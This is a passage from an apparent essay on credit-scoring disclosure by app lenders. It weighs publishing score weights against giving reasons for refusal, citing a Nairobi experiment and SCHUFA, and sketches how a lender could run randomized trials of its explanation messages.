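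Giving borrowers only the main reasons reveals less than publishing the formula, but a notice that names a feature without saying whether it raises or lowers the score could be worse for the lender. In the worked example, half of the borrowers can shift the feature. Suppose the notice leads all of these borrowers to act, but half of them guess the wrong direction and shift the feature just as far. The variance of the shift across all borrowers is then 1/2, compared with 1/4 when they know the direction. Even with the best possible weight on the feature, the lender's error is 0.209, compared with 0.141 when the formula is published.

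This result depends on borrowers trusting their guesses. Borrowers who realized they didn't know whether a feature raised or lowered their score would do nothing, and the lender would lose no accuracy. In Nairobi, though, people facing hidden rules often acted on wrong guesses. The problem hardly arises for features whose effect is obvious, such as late payments.

Which explanation the lender gives probably matters more than how much detail it includes. Telling the vegetable seller that three more punctual repayments would have been enough encourages behaviour that may make her a safer borrower, provided that she doesn't borrow elsewhere to make them. But following this advice means paying three more loan fees, so the lender has its own reason to offer it.

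Weights are the only kind of disclosure for which an experiment has measured the loss of accuracy. The Nairobi rules used phone habits that people could change within a week, whereas most of SCHUFA's points in the table above depend on years of history or on paying debts, so publishing a rule like SCHUFA's would probably reduce accuracy less. An app lender whose new customers have no history may have little besides phone habits to score them on, which makes the Nairobi figures more relevant to first loans. For later loans, publishing the weights on past repayment would probably reduce accuracy much less.

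No published trial appears to have varied what a live app lender tells borrowers about their scores and then tracked whether they repaid. The Nairobi participants had no loans, the phone lessons in Malawi explained prices and due dates but not scoring, and the FICO trial involved student loans and no scoring rule. No trial in any kind of lending seems to have compared different reasons for refusal, or compared explanations that name an easily faked feature with ones that don't.

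An app lender could test this fairly cheaply by randomly assigning the wording of its messages. It would have to follow customers through several loans, because a change that improves repayment on the next loan can still increase default on later, larger ones. It would also need credit bureau data to see whether people were repaying with money borrowed from other apps. And it would have to assign messages by town rather than by person, because borrowers who got an explanation would soon share it with those who didn't.
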